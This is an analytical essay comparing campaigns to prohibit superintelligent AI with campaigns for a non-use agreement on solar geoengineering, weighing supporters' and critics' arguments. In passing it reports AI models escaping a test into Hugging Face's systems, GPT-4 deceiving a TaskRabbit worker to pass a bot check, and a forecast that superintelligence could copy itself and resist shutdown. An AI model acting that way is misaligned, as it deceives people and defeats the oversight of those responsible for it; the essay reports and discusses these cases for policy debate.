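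PauseAI urges individual countries to act at once, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are based. But it concedes that countries and companies will not risk their competitive advantage for long while others continue. It therefore wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. It also expects training to become cheaper until perhaps anyone can afford it, so it suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on improving chips. A halt that started with a few companies could therefore end up restricting academic publishing and hardware research.

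*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published in November 2023, includes draft text for a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a set amount of computation. The moratorium would last until experts and policymakers were confident that people could develop and deploy more advanced systems safely.

### The statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, about thirty words long, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Governments could lift it only once most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and under control, and once the public strongly supported it.

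The organisers' 2023 letter called for a halt to training the next generation of models, whatever their capabilities. Their 2025 statement targets a system that does not yet exist, so a company could arguably keep training larger models as long as it was not developing superintelligence. The new demand is narrower in that respect but much stronger in others, since a prohibition would need the force of law and would have no end date.

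The Future of Life Institute's statement is short partly because of its purpose, which its preamble describes as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who privately share a worry may keep quiet if they think they are alone, and a list of names shows them that others share it. The preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of civil liberties to human extinction, and any one of them could move someone to sign. A longer text with a compute threshold or an inspection plan would have given people more to disagree about.

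The signatories were an unusually mixed group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the version of the launch announcement now on the institute's website, lists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, among the researchers. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Others included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the actor Stephen Fry, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. By January 2026, according to the British peer Baroness Foster, 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed.

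The list of signatories is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence does not follow party lines. It is weaker evidence about whether superintelligence can be made safe, because only a small share of the signatories have relevant expertise. The institute did not claim to have surveyed AI researchers, and its announcement names nobody who runs a leading AI laboratory.

The demand is partly about consent, because the prohibition would stay in place until the public accepted superintelligence, even if researchers agreed that it would be safe. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that the companies had never asked humanity "if this is OK". The signatories assume that scientists could one day conclude that superintelligence would be safe, whereas campaigners against solar geoengineering say that the risks of solar geoengineering can never be fully known.

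### What the poll measured

At the same time, the Future of Life Institute released an opinion poll to show that the public had not consented. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% of American adults either oppose superhuman AI altogether or want it held back until developers have shown that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% support the "status quo of fast, unregulated development".

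The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including designing better AI systems. They also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks, that proponents expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The description is reasonably balanced, although the sentence about speed may have alarmed some respondents.

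The 64% combines the 30% who said superhuman AI should never be developed with the 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The first group wants a stricter prohibition than the one in the statement, while the second group's view is close to the statement's scientific condition. Another 16% were ambiguous, and 16% were "bought in", the firm's label for people who want development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

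The 5% figure is less solid than the 64%. It covers respondents who chose "as quickly as possible", which the institute describes as support for the status quo. But the companies developing AI could just as well describe their work as normal business, an option that another 11% or so chose. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further in the announcement and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes everyone who did not pick the fastest option, even people with no clear view.

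The survey also asked about general approaches to advanced AI. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe, the same percentage as in the question on superhuman AI. Respondents could support several approaches, and some chose conflicting ones. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular option, yet 52% also supported unrestricted development. That subgroup has a larger margin of error, but the pattern suggests that some respondents agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. Support for any single policy is therefore probably weaker than the percentages suggest.

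Ignorance of AI does not explain the opposition. The firm tested respondents on what current systems can do, and 72% of those with high scores wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, respondents who wanted development to continue were more likely to rate their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a later survey, conducted in June 2026, in which 1,007 likely voters preferred required safeguards both to a ban and to no regulation. Most questions showed respondents the strongest objection to each option before they chose. The institute is an advocacy group that favours regulation. Its survey asked different questions from the earlier one, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that most Americans want proof of safety first, and that fewer would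 choose a ban if they thought mandatory safeguards could provide that proof.

### The argument for a prohibition

The statement makes a demand with hardly any argument, but its supporters have explained their reasoning elsewhere. They first claim that nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than people. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, writes in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, that no technical means of controlling such a system is in sight. Some people in the industry agree. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused developers of "gambling with our lives". A few hours later his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams'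 *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*).

Campaigners also point to the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), the head of ControlAI, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". The incident is strong evidence that developers can lose track of the systems they already have. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because better containment might have prevented this escape. But the campaigners only have to show that control is unsolved, not that it is impossible, because they want it solved before anyone builds superintelligence.

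Browne thinks losing control of superintelligence would be worse than losing control of other dangerous technologies. He expects a superintelligent system to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. A government that built a superintelligent system for military advantage would then be giving up control of its most powerful weapon.

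Proponents also argue that companies cannot stop alone, even if they see the danger. Coxon said that worried developers still fear slowing down because a rival company or country could forge ahead. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath makes the same point by citing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Hunt sees no sign that companies can or will arrange this themselves, so he argues that governments must do it.

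This works best if most of the companies share Hassabis's stated preference. A law binding everyone would then let those companies do what they already wanted, and enforcement could be fairly light. If some would rather win the race, each of those would gain by cheating while the others complied, and governments would need much stronger enforcement. Public statements by chief executives cannot settle which is true.

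Supporters also argue that the harm from superintelligence could be irreversible, whereas governments usually regulate a technology after it has done some damage and improve the rules as they learn. Browne contrasts superintelligence with the first nuclear test in 1945. Some scientists had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations, found the danger extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence, only a range of personal estimates. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Such estimates are judgements, not measured frequencies, so they can't establish how large the risk is. Supporters of a prohibition reply that the risk does not have to be large to justify one. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, recorded in Hansard (2026), Lord Strasburger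 argued that even a 1% risk would be "unthinkable" in aviation or the nuclear industry.

If all this is right, rules about how people use AI would come too late. The British government regulates most AI at the point of use, through existing authorities in fields such as medicine and finance. Lord Clement-Jones objected in the same debate that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. On this view, governments have to act during development, while people are still in charge. The proponents of a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering also want to act before the technology exists, but they fear that a few powerful states would control it, whereas the AI campaigners fear that nobody would control superintelligence.

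Supporters add that people would give up less under a prohibition than it seems, because narrower tools could still provide the benefits of AI. Aguirre says that many people want powerful AI for science and medicine, and that companies have a separate ambition to build systems designed to replace people. This claim is essential to the case but is its least developed part. Some of the hoped-for benefits, such as solving scientific problems that human researchers have failed to solve, might require systems close to the prohibited kind.

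People who accept the argument still disagree about whether governments can ban superintelligence without also stopping the training of larger models. Miotti thinks they can, and wants other AI development to continue. Yudkowsky thought a ban on superintelligence alone would be ineffective, because a laboratory could create it without noticing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, take the same view in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so the halt would have to cover all work that advances general AI, and it could last for decades.

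### A ban or a safety requirement

Stuart Russell, who signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, interprets the statement more mildly than its wording suggests. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", he says in the launch announcement. He describes it as a proposal to "require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction. On this reading, the law would let developers pursue superintelligence but require them to prove that it is safe, much as a company must show that a new medicine is safe before selling it.

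In September 2026, Aguirre described the institute's aims in similar terms, telling Scripps News (*Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*) that a developer should have to demonstrate control of an AI system to someone "who can say no" before building it. He was speaking about regulating advanced AI in general, but the rule he described is a form of licensing.

Russell's reading fits the statement's requirement for broad scientific consensus fairly well, but not its requirement for public buy-in, since a drug company does not need the public's enthusiasm to sell a safe drug. Broad consensus among scientists is also harder to obtain than a regulator's approval. A developer with convincing evidence of safety might therefore satisfy Russell and still be forbidden to proceed. Other signatories read the text more strictly. Browne calls for governments to prevent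 the development of superintelligence "outright", although he too mentions the conditions for lifting the ban. The statement's broad support depends partly on this ambiguity, which legislators would have to resolve to turn the statement into law.

### Lord Hunt and ControlAI in 2026

Lord Hunt opened the January debate in the House of Lords by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI for its support but asked for somewhat less than the organisation does. He called himself "no Luddite", praised the government's use of AI in public services, and said he wanted development to proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner".

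Hunt answered the objection that it is too early to legislate with an example he credited to another peer, Baroness Harding. The Warnock committee, which advised the government on fertility treatment, proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos at a time when nobody could keep one alive in the laboratory for more than two days. The rule settled a moral question before the science made it urgent, and Hunt argued that the clear framework later helped British embryo research to flourish. A country can therefore legislate for a capability nobody has yet. But the embryo rule was workable because anyone can count 14 days, and there is no comparable measure of when an AI system becomes superintelligent.

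Hunt does not think that bad relations between the great powers rule out an agreement. His precedents are a major nuclear weapons treaty signed in the 1980s, during the Cold War, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which 98% of the world's countries have now ratified. He argues that the leading military powers would benefit from an AI agreement too, since they could lose control of their own military systems. In both precedents, though, states knew what the weapons did and had large stocks of them to give up. With superintelligence, they would be giving up something whose value and danger they can only estimate.

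Several peers supported him, including the Bishop of Hereford, who called an international moratorium "the only safe way forward". Baroness Neville-Jones accepted that the danger was real and thought a moratorium highly desirable, but saw no chance of one while Donald Trump was president. She preferred to start in Britain by requiring companies to report what they were developing. For the government, Baroness Lloyd defended the existing approach and the voluntary testing of models by the AI Security Institute, and said Britain's safety also depended on being competitive in AI.

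ControlAI's case is more uncompromising. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti describes superintelligence as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems" that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Few people would defend building something uncontrollable, so on this definition the case for a ban is almost automatic. The disagreement is then over whether the companies' projects would produce such systems. A company that believes it can build a controllable superintelligence would deny that Miotti's definition applies to what it is building.

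By then the leaders of several AI companies were calling for "pacing", a coordinated slowdown of frontier development. Miotti rejects this, arguing that slower development would still end in superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes such calls and asks for practical solutions.

Miotti and Browne both now present the issue as one of national security. They argue that a superintelligent system would threaten the sovereignty of every state, including the one that built it. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that this shift matters more than whether the British Parliament passes a ban, because governments will accept economic costs for security that they would not accept for technology policy. The framing is also risky for the campaigners, because a security ministry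 that takes superintelligence seriously may conclude that its country should build it first.

Miotti responds by proposing a coalition in which Britain and the United States ban superintelligence at home and then seek bilateral agreements with other countries, "backed by credible deterrence" and by Western control over the supply of advanced chips. He does not want a global regulator, and unlike PauseAI's plan, his does not depend on every country signing. He would also let AI development for defence continue. Yudkowsky had ruled out military exceptions in 2023 because he thought China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Miotti's exemption makes it easier to win support for a ban in Washington, but it would give Beijing less reason to believe that the Americans had stopped.

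## The case against the non-use agreement

Researchers who work on solar geoengineering objected to the non-use letter soon after it appeared in January 2022. Biermann describes a "Twitter barrage" in which a few of them called it "undemocratic", "illiberal" and "foolish". Scientists responded more fully in early 2023 with two open letters in favour of research. More than 110 physical and biological scientists signed one, which Oregon State University has republished. Claudia Wieners, a climate scientist at Utrecht University, where Biermann also works, wrote the other with six colleagues. It had around 50 supporters when the news service Carbon Pulse printed it as *Solar Radiation Modification* (2023). Wieners, Hofbauer and colleagues (2023) then published it in a journal as *Solar radiation modification is risky, but so is rejecting it*.

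These critics are not calling for solar geoengineering to be deployed. The philosopher Peter Singer (2023), comparing the rival letters, wrote that no responsible person would claim the world is ready for deployment, so the debate is about research that might eventually make it feasible. Wieners and colleagues declare that they work on the subject and so have an interest in funding for it.

### The risks of refusing

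Wieners and colleagues agree with the campaigners that cutting emissions is the safest answer to warming and the only one that deals with its cause, but they doubt it will be enough. The scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C assume that by 2060 people will be removing more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, using techniques still under development. The climate may also react more strongly than expected, since the IPCC's range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide is 2 to 5°C. Even 1.5°C of warming may do severe damage if it pushes ecosystems or parts of the climate system past a tipping point.

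If any of these fears comes true, a world that has ruled out solar geoengineering will have given up an option that might have reduced the harm. Wieners and colleagues therefore propose a "Golden Rule" that anyone who assesses the risks of the technology must weigh them against the climate risks it would reduce. *Chemotherapy for the climate*, an opinion piece by Wieners aimed at the Utrecht campaigners, compares banning the research to banning chemotherapy on the grounds that doctors must not poison their patients. The comparison works in one respect, because a treatment that would harm a healthy person can save a sick one. But doctors learned what chemotherapy does by treating many patients, each of whom could refuse, whereas there is only one climate and no country could opt out of solar geoengineering.

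People who all want research disagree about a factual question, how bad the side effects would be. David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, told a panel in New York in September 2026 that 25 years of study had found "no showstoppers". He thinks the harms of a relatively small amount of cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, look small compared with the benefits (reported in *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*). The legal scholar Ted Parson wrote something similar in *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* (2025). The climate scientist Alan Robock objected that research does not suggest the side effects are well understood and small, and added that this is why scientists are still doing it.

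Other findings give Robock some support. *Climate panel backs moratorium on tech to dim Sun* (Hood, 2023) cites several studies finding that dimming sunlight would probably disrupt the monsoons of South Asia and West Africa, on which hundreds of millions of people depend for food. *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* (Mathur, 2026) reports that UNEP's latest assessment also finds major knowledge gaps. Keith's estimate depends heavily on his assumption that a restrained operator would keep the cooling modest and balanced, and the campaigners doubt that the world would get such an operator.

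Campaigners accept that the fear of excessive warming is the best argument against their position. In November 2026 delegates at the UN climate conference in Antalya failed to agree a main decision, and the draft they rejected had acknowledged that warming would probably pass 1.5°C within a few years. That same week Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues published a longer version of *Precaution Means Non-Use* in the journal *Earth System Governance*. They argue that solar geoengineering would tie later generations to a programme that they could not stop abruptly without a sharp rebound in temperature. They also argue that the Paris Agreement's goal refers to pathways with little or no overshoot, so a large overshoot masked with aerosols would still be a failure to meet it. That seems right, but it leaves open what a government should do once the goal has been missed.

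The two sides are closer in method than they sound, because the campaigners also consider the costs of not acting. Their paper *Precaution Means Non-Use* describes the precautionary principle as a process in which scientists first assess the impacts and uncertainties, and decision-makers then weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The main disagreement is about whether governments will cut emissions, which is the campaigners' alternative to a second intervention. Aarti Gupta, one of the campaign's leaders, said the failure in Antalya should make people "even more wary" of using overshoot to promote the technology. Anyone who shares the fears of Wieners and colleagues would draw the opposite lesson from that failure.

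### Banning the experiments that could show the risks

The signatories of the non-use letter want to ban outdoor experiments partly because the risks are unknown. Critics reply that a ban would keep researchers from learning what the risks are. Wieners and colleagues report that funders spent about $52 million on solar geoengineering research between 2008 and 2018, less than 0.2 per cent of the more than $30 billion spent on climate research in general.

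They also argue that ignorance about solar geoengineering is dangerous even if deploying it is a bad idea, which should trouble opponents of deployment. A government facing a run of deadly heatwaves and a frightened public would need evidence of the harm to keep refusing. Without that evidence, they write, the right decision "might be difficult to uphold".

Biermann first replied that critics had misread the letter, which prohibits no research except outdoor experiments. But he also wrote that public research money, including military funding, should go to cutting emissions instead, and he expects the agreement to discourage private funders. Climate modelling would still be legal, but that would be of little help to a modeller who lost both public and private funding. Wieners and colleagues call the proposal a de facto inhibition on research, which seems a fair forecast of its effect, even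 though the letter's text is narrower.

The campaigners' second answer is that small experiments could not settle how the global climate would respond. Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist and a co-author of the November article, says that only full-scale deployment could, and by then people would be living with the consequences. But small experiments can help show how particles form and clump in the stratosphere and how they change its chemistry, which are among the uncertainties that limit the models. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers but also say that nobody could gather the necessary evidence safely, in which case developers could never meet that burden.

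The deeper disagreement is about what kind of knowledge is missing. Campaigners think the decisive uncertainties are political and that measuring aerosols can't resolve them. Some recent evidence suggests that science would have less influence than researchers hope. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded two studies of how governments might negotiate over deployment. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports that strategic competition and state sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations and that participants often overlooked scientific experts. ARIA concludes that the world needs a stronger independent evidence base, but a campaigner could conclude that governments would ignore this evidence too.

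Keith says that trusted assessment of existing science is needed much more than new science. If he is right, a ban on experiments would do less harm than Wieners and colleagues suppose, and the campaigners' demand that governments keep solar geoengineering from becoming an established option in IPCC assessments would do more harm.

Campaigners also want to restrain research because they expect it to weaken emission cuts. Wieners and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which people who learned about solar geoengineering became, if anything, more willing to support cuts. They concede that other researchers contest these studies and that politicians may not behave like survey respondents. The second concession is important because campaigners worry mainly about oil companies and governments. Research might also strengthen emission cuts if it showed that the technology does not work and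 so ended unfounded hopes of a quick fix. Neither side can yet settle this factual dispute.

*Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (Parson, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2024), published in the same journal as the original proposal, sets out an alternative to a ban. It proposes assessing the technology alongside other climate risks and responses, governing research separately from deployment, treating unwelcome results even-handedly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. It also proposes to "harness normalization", which the campaigners fear, as a route to effective assessment and governance.

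### Who speaks for the vulnerable countries

Campaigners justify non-use partly by the interests of poor countries, and critics ask who authorised them to do so. Wieners and colleagues point out that knowledge of solar geoengineering is concentrated in a few rich countries. They argue that a decision to stop research now would therefore be made mostly by privileged people who have the means to do the research or oppose it, and would be "an undemocratic act in itself". McLaren, who signed the letter, acknowledged in 2023 that the campaign might appear to be co-opting the victims of climate injustice, since it had made its demands "without first engaging with those whose interests they claim to be defending".

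Some Africans share the complaint. In December 2025 *The Guardian* urged British ministers to pull back from solar geoengineering research. The Ghanaian researcher Portia Adade Williams and Angela Churie Kallhauge replied that shutting research down would misrepresent African views, silence scientists and leave people more vulnerable, according to Geoengineering News (2025), in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (December'2025)*. The same month a network of African scientists launched the website of an African research hub on climate intervention. The hub grew out of grants and workshops from the Degrees Initiative, a British NGO that helps researchers in developing countries evaluate the technology.

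The campaigners answer by citing the African environment ministers, Mexico, and the Pacific island states that helped to block a resolution at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly that the campaigners considered permissive. In December 2025, alongside the next Assembly, the African group opened talks among willing states on a non-use agreement. The campaigners also argue that taking part in research, by hosting workshops or training modellers, gives a country no say over whether someone else sprays the stratosphere. In his reply to the social scientist Holly Buck, who had argued for an American research programme, Biermann asked whether the US Senate would ever hand effective control to the Global South, where more than 80% of humanity lives.

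The objection is weaker now that African ministers have taken up the demand than it was in January 2022, when the campaign consisted of academics. Ministers have a mandate to speak for their states, which neither Biermann nor Adade Williams has. Their citizens and scientists may still disagree with them, and African officials differ in emphasis. At a workshop in Accra in 2026, Ghana's minister for climate change said that the country needed to take part in international discussions of such technologies. George Manful, who advises the chair of the African climate negotiators, said there that Africa must not become a testing ground and that a governance framework should come before any decision on research (both reported in the Ghanaian Times' *Experts urge caution as Ghana explores solar radiation modification*). The dispute is about who may decide, so climate modelling cannot resolve it.

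### Restraining only the careful

The states that would sign the agreement and keep it are probably those that never meant to deploy without consent. Critics infer that a ban would restrain open, accountable researchers but not reckless governments and billionaires. Opponents of the AI letters make much the same argument about rival laboratories. Wieners and colleagues add that transparent, widely shared research would stop a rogue actor from monopolising the knowledge.

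Biermann accepts that unilateral use is a real danger. He rejects a race to develop the technology first, and wants the agreement to come with effective monitoring and "powerful controls" by like-minded governments and the UN. This is hard to reconcile with the campaign's claim that the UN is too weak to govern deployment. His better argument is that researchers would be developing technology that reckless actors could use. He writes that the researchers mean well and most oppose deployment at this stage, but that their views will not matter once the technology exists and more powerful people take it over.

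Which side is right depends on how much a reckless actor needs other people's research. The logistics study by Smith and Wagner suggests that it needs little for the aircraft, but it would need far more to choose latitudes and doses that spare the monsoons. A research ban might therefore do little to prevent a determined government from spraying, while making it much more likely to spray badly. But a ban could have more effect on less determined governments, which might never consider spraying unless respectable scientists had made it look practical. There is hardly any evidence on either of these predictions about political behaviour.

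### A moratorium on deployment alone

In September 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and heads of international organisations, proposed forbidding deployment and letting research continue, as McLaren does. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, chaired the commission, and its members included former leaders or ministers from Pakistan, Niger, Indonesia and Kiribati. Hood reports that it asked for national moratoriums on deployment, which each government could adopt without waiting for a treaty. Research and experiments would go ahead under international supervision, and only in jurisdictions with strong environmental safeguards.

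Under the compromise, the campaigners would have to accept outdoor experiments, while researchers who already consider deployment premature would give up nothing they now want. The campaigners' gain would depend on how firmly the moratorium held and how it could end.

In *Hazy Ideas*, the historian Nils Gilman would let governments reconsider deployment only after every condition in three groups had been met. The first group concerns the climate and would require, for example, that global temperature stay more than 2 to 2.5°C above its pre-industrial level for five to ten years, despite the greatest feasible effort to cut emissions. The second requires scientific consensus, at over 90% confidence, on the global and regional effects of a specific scheme. The third requires a ratified international framework with powers of oversight, enforcement and compensation. Meeting all the conditions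 would start a global reassessment but would not itself permit deployment.

Gilman says the moratorium should not be indefinite, but it would be hard to lift. A reader of his essay pointed out that if a bloc of oil-producing states refused to cut emissions, the world could never show it had made the greatest feasible effort. The first condition could then remain unmet even while the climate was in deep trouble. By Horton's test for moratoriums, conditions this onerous come close to a ban on deployment, though they would not restrict research.

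### A norm that deployment is premature

The Just Security article supports research and considers deployment premature, yet it argues against even this kind of moratorium. It predicts that governments would disagree about nearly everything in it, starting with its purpose. Some would use it to stop the technology for good, some as cover for research, and some to pause deployment only until rules exist to govern it. They would also disagree about where research ends and deployment begins, whether private firms are covered, and what would end the pause. States that wanted to keep their options open would demand weak terms or stay out, so the moratorium might bind only those already inclined to behave responsibly.

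Critics also fear that a non-use agreement would outlast its purpose. They cite the International Whaling Commission, whose members paused commercial whaling in 1982 until scientists had assessed the stocks. The pause has since become a ban in practice. They also cite a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which asked governments to hold off on geoengineering in the absence of "transparent and effective control and regulatory mechanisms". Governments could argue for decades about what counts as effective. But the whaling pause is a failure only to someone who wanted whaling to resume, and an opponent of solar geoengineering might find it encouraging.

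The remaining objections concern research. The word "moratorium" suggests that an activity is undesirable as well as postponed, which could deter funders and push some work out of public view. Opening negotiations might look like an admission that research must wait until they conclude, which might never happen.

Instead of a treaty, some critics propose that governments, funders and research institutions each declare that deployment is premature. Any of them could do so immediately, without agreeing on when it would stop being premature. Governments would also set rules for their own researchers, such as a public register of projects, environmental assessments of significant outdoor experiments, and limits on how much material an experiment may release. Governments could also invite scientists from the Global South to take part and coordinate research through international bodies.

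This norm would be much easier to start than a moratorium, but it would promise much less. A government could abandon it by announcing that the time had come, and the African and Pacific states that want a commitment against use would learn only what other countries currently think. "Premature" also implies that a right time may arrive, which the campaigners deny. The authors concede that the norm would not stop an irresponsible state from deploying early, but think "neither would a moratorium or anything else". If so, the case for a moratorium depends on how much it would restrain governments that are tempted to deploy but still care what others think, and the authors do not examine those governments.

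## The case against the AI letters, and the call to slow down instead

Some critics of the March 2023 open letter thought the signatories had exaggerated what AI could do, while others thought they had understated the danger. Critics of the 2025 statement mostly asked how anyone could carry out a worldwide prohibition and what the world would give up under one. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies accepted much of the campaigners' warning but proposed slowing development rather than stopping it.

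### The objections to the 2023 letter

The letter's organisers had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that describes language models as stringing words together plausibly without understanding them. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the paper, disowned the letter within days. DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, published their statement. They agreed with some recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought the talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms companies were already causing. They listed exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing software as a mind makes people trust it too much and blame it for decisions its builders made.

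They proposed regulation that would require developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for their products' output. They agreed with the signatories that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions, but they also opposed leaving those decisions to academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

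Staff at the Future of Life Institute replied that AI already competed with people at many tasks, and that no known law of nature would stop it from becoming more general. They conceded they might be wrong about this. For readers who still thought general AI was hype, they gave examples that did not depend on it. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to design medicines could propose new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had documented how GPT-4 could trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. They also cited the institute's support for the EU's AI Act and for American risk standards as evidence that it cared about present harms.

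That record is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but it does less to answer the complaint about remedies, because a pause in training would have done nothing for the workers on the critics' list. Events have since weakened the critics' claim that the dangers were imaginary. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was Mitchell's employer when she criticised the letter. But people at OpenAI had built those models and set up the test they escaped from, which fits the critics' view that responsibility lies with the builders.

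Other critics thought the pause was too crude or that nobody could enforce it. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at MIT in April 2023 that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it lacked technical detail about where to pause. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time, and that its work on top of GPT-4 raised safety issues the letter had left out. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, objected that only governments could make every team stop, and that it would set a terrible precedent for governments to halt technologies they did not understand. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an online discussion with Ng for regulating products but not research.

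Bernoff, a writer who analysed the letter on his blog, called it purely symbolic. He expected any international agreement to take about a decade, and he doubted that China, Russia or Saudi Arabia could be trusted to keep one.

The institute's staff suggested a limit on training compute, which would have answered Mitchell's question at least roughly. The signatories had also accepted Ng's point that governments might have to act, so they disagreed with him about whether governments should. Nobody answered Altman's objection. If OpenAI had no larger model in training, a six-month ban on larger models would have affected it little, and the work Altman thought risky would have continued.

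OpenAI's competitors would also have gained from the pause. Spinellis argued in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that it mainly targeted OpenAI and gave other companies, including several that employed signatories, time to catch up. When asked about other countries, the institute replied that six months was too short for catching up. That reply works less well for companies, because a laboratory that had not yet matched GPT-4 could have kept training up to that level while OpenAI waited. Musk, the best-known signatory, founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. The pause could still have been wise, but it would not have treated the companies equally.

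Yudkowsky refused to sign because he expected the safety work to take decades. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later rejected the 2023 pause for almost the opposite reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time. He argues that the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

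Amodei has a point about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time for regulators, auditors and shared safety rules, none of which required better models. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei, wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow development deliberately. Six months would not have been enough to produce those tools, but starting in 2023 might have helped.

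The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also declined to sign, though he was glad at first that the letter existed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he calls that a mistake. He thinks the letter weakened a better one-sentence statement that followed in May 2023. Its signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He also complains that opponents have used the pause letter ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted a pause in 2023.

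### The objections to the 2025 statement

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, called the October 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. Mowshowitz, who did sign this one, recounts the argument that followed. Ball asked what the prohibition would look like in practice. He argued that somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless countries coordinated, and he expected coordination to produce a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he thought would be worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed this and treated the statement as a demand to stop AI altogether.

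Ball's objection applies most directly to the strictest proposals, such as PauseAI's plan for a worldwide treaty and agency, and less to Miotti's smaller coalition. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the statement by arguing that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out a plan afterwards. He also asked why even Ball's version of the plan would be worse than doing nothing. Another respondent pointed out that governments ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has international inspectors but no world police. Ball could answer that inspectors can recognise a nerve agent, but would have to recognise a superintelligence before anyone had seen one.

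Ball and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also disagreed about whether the signatories should have defined their terms. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had settled the legal meaning of "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Both points have held up, since legislators wrote definitions of superintelligence once they had a reason to, but the sponsors of the main American bill changed theirs within three weeks.

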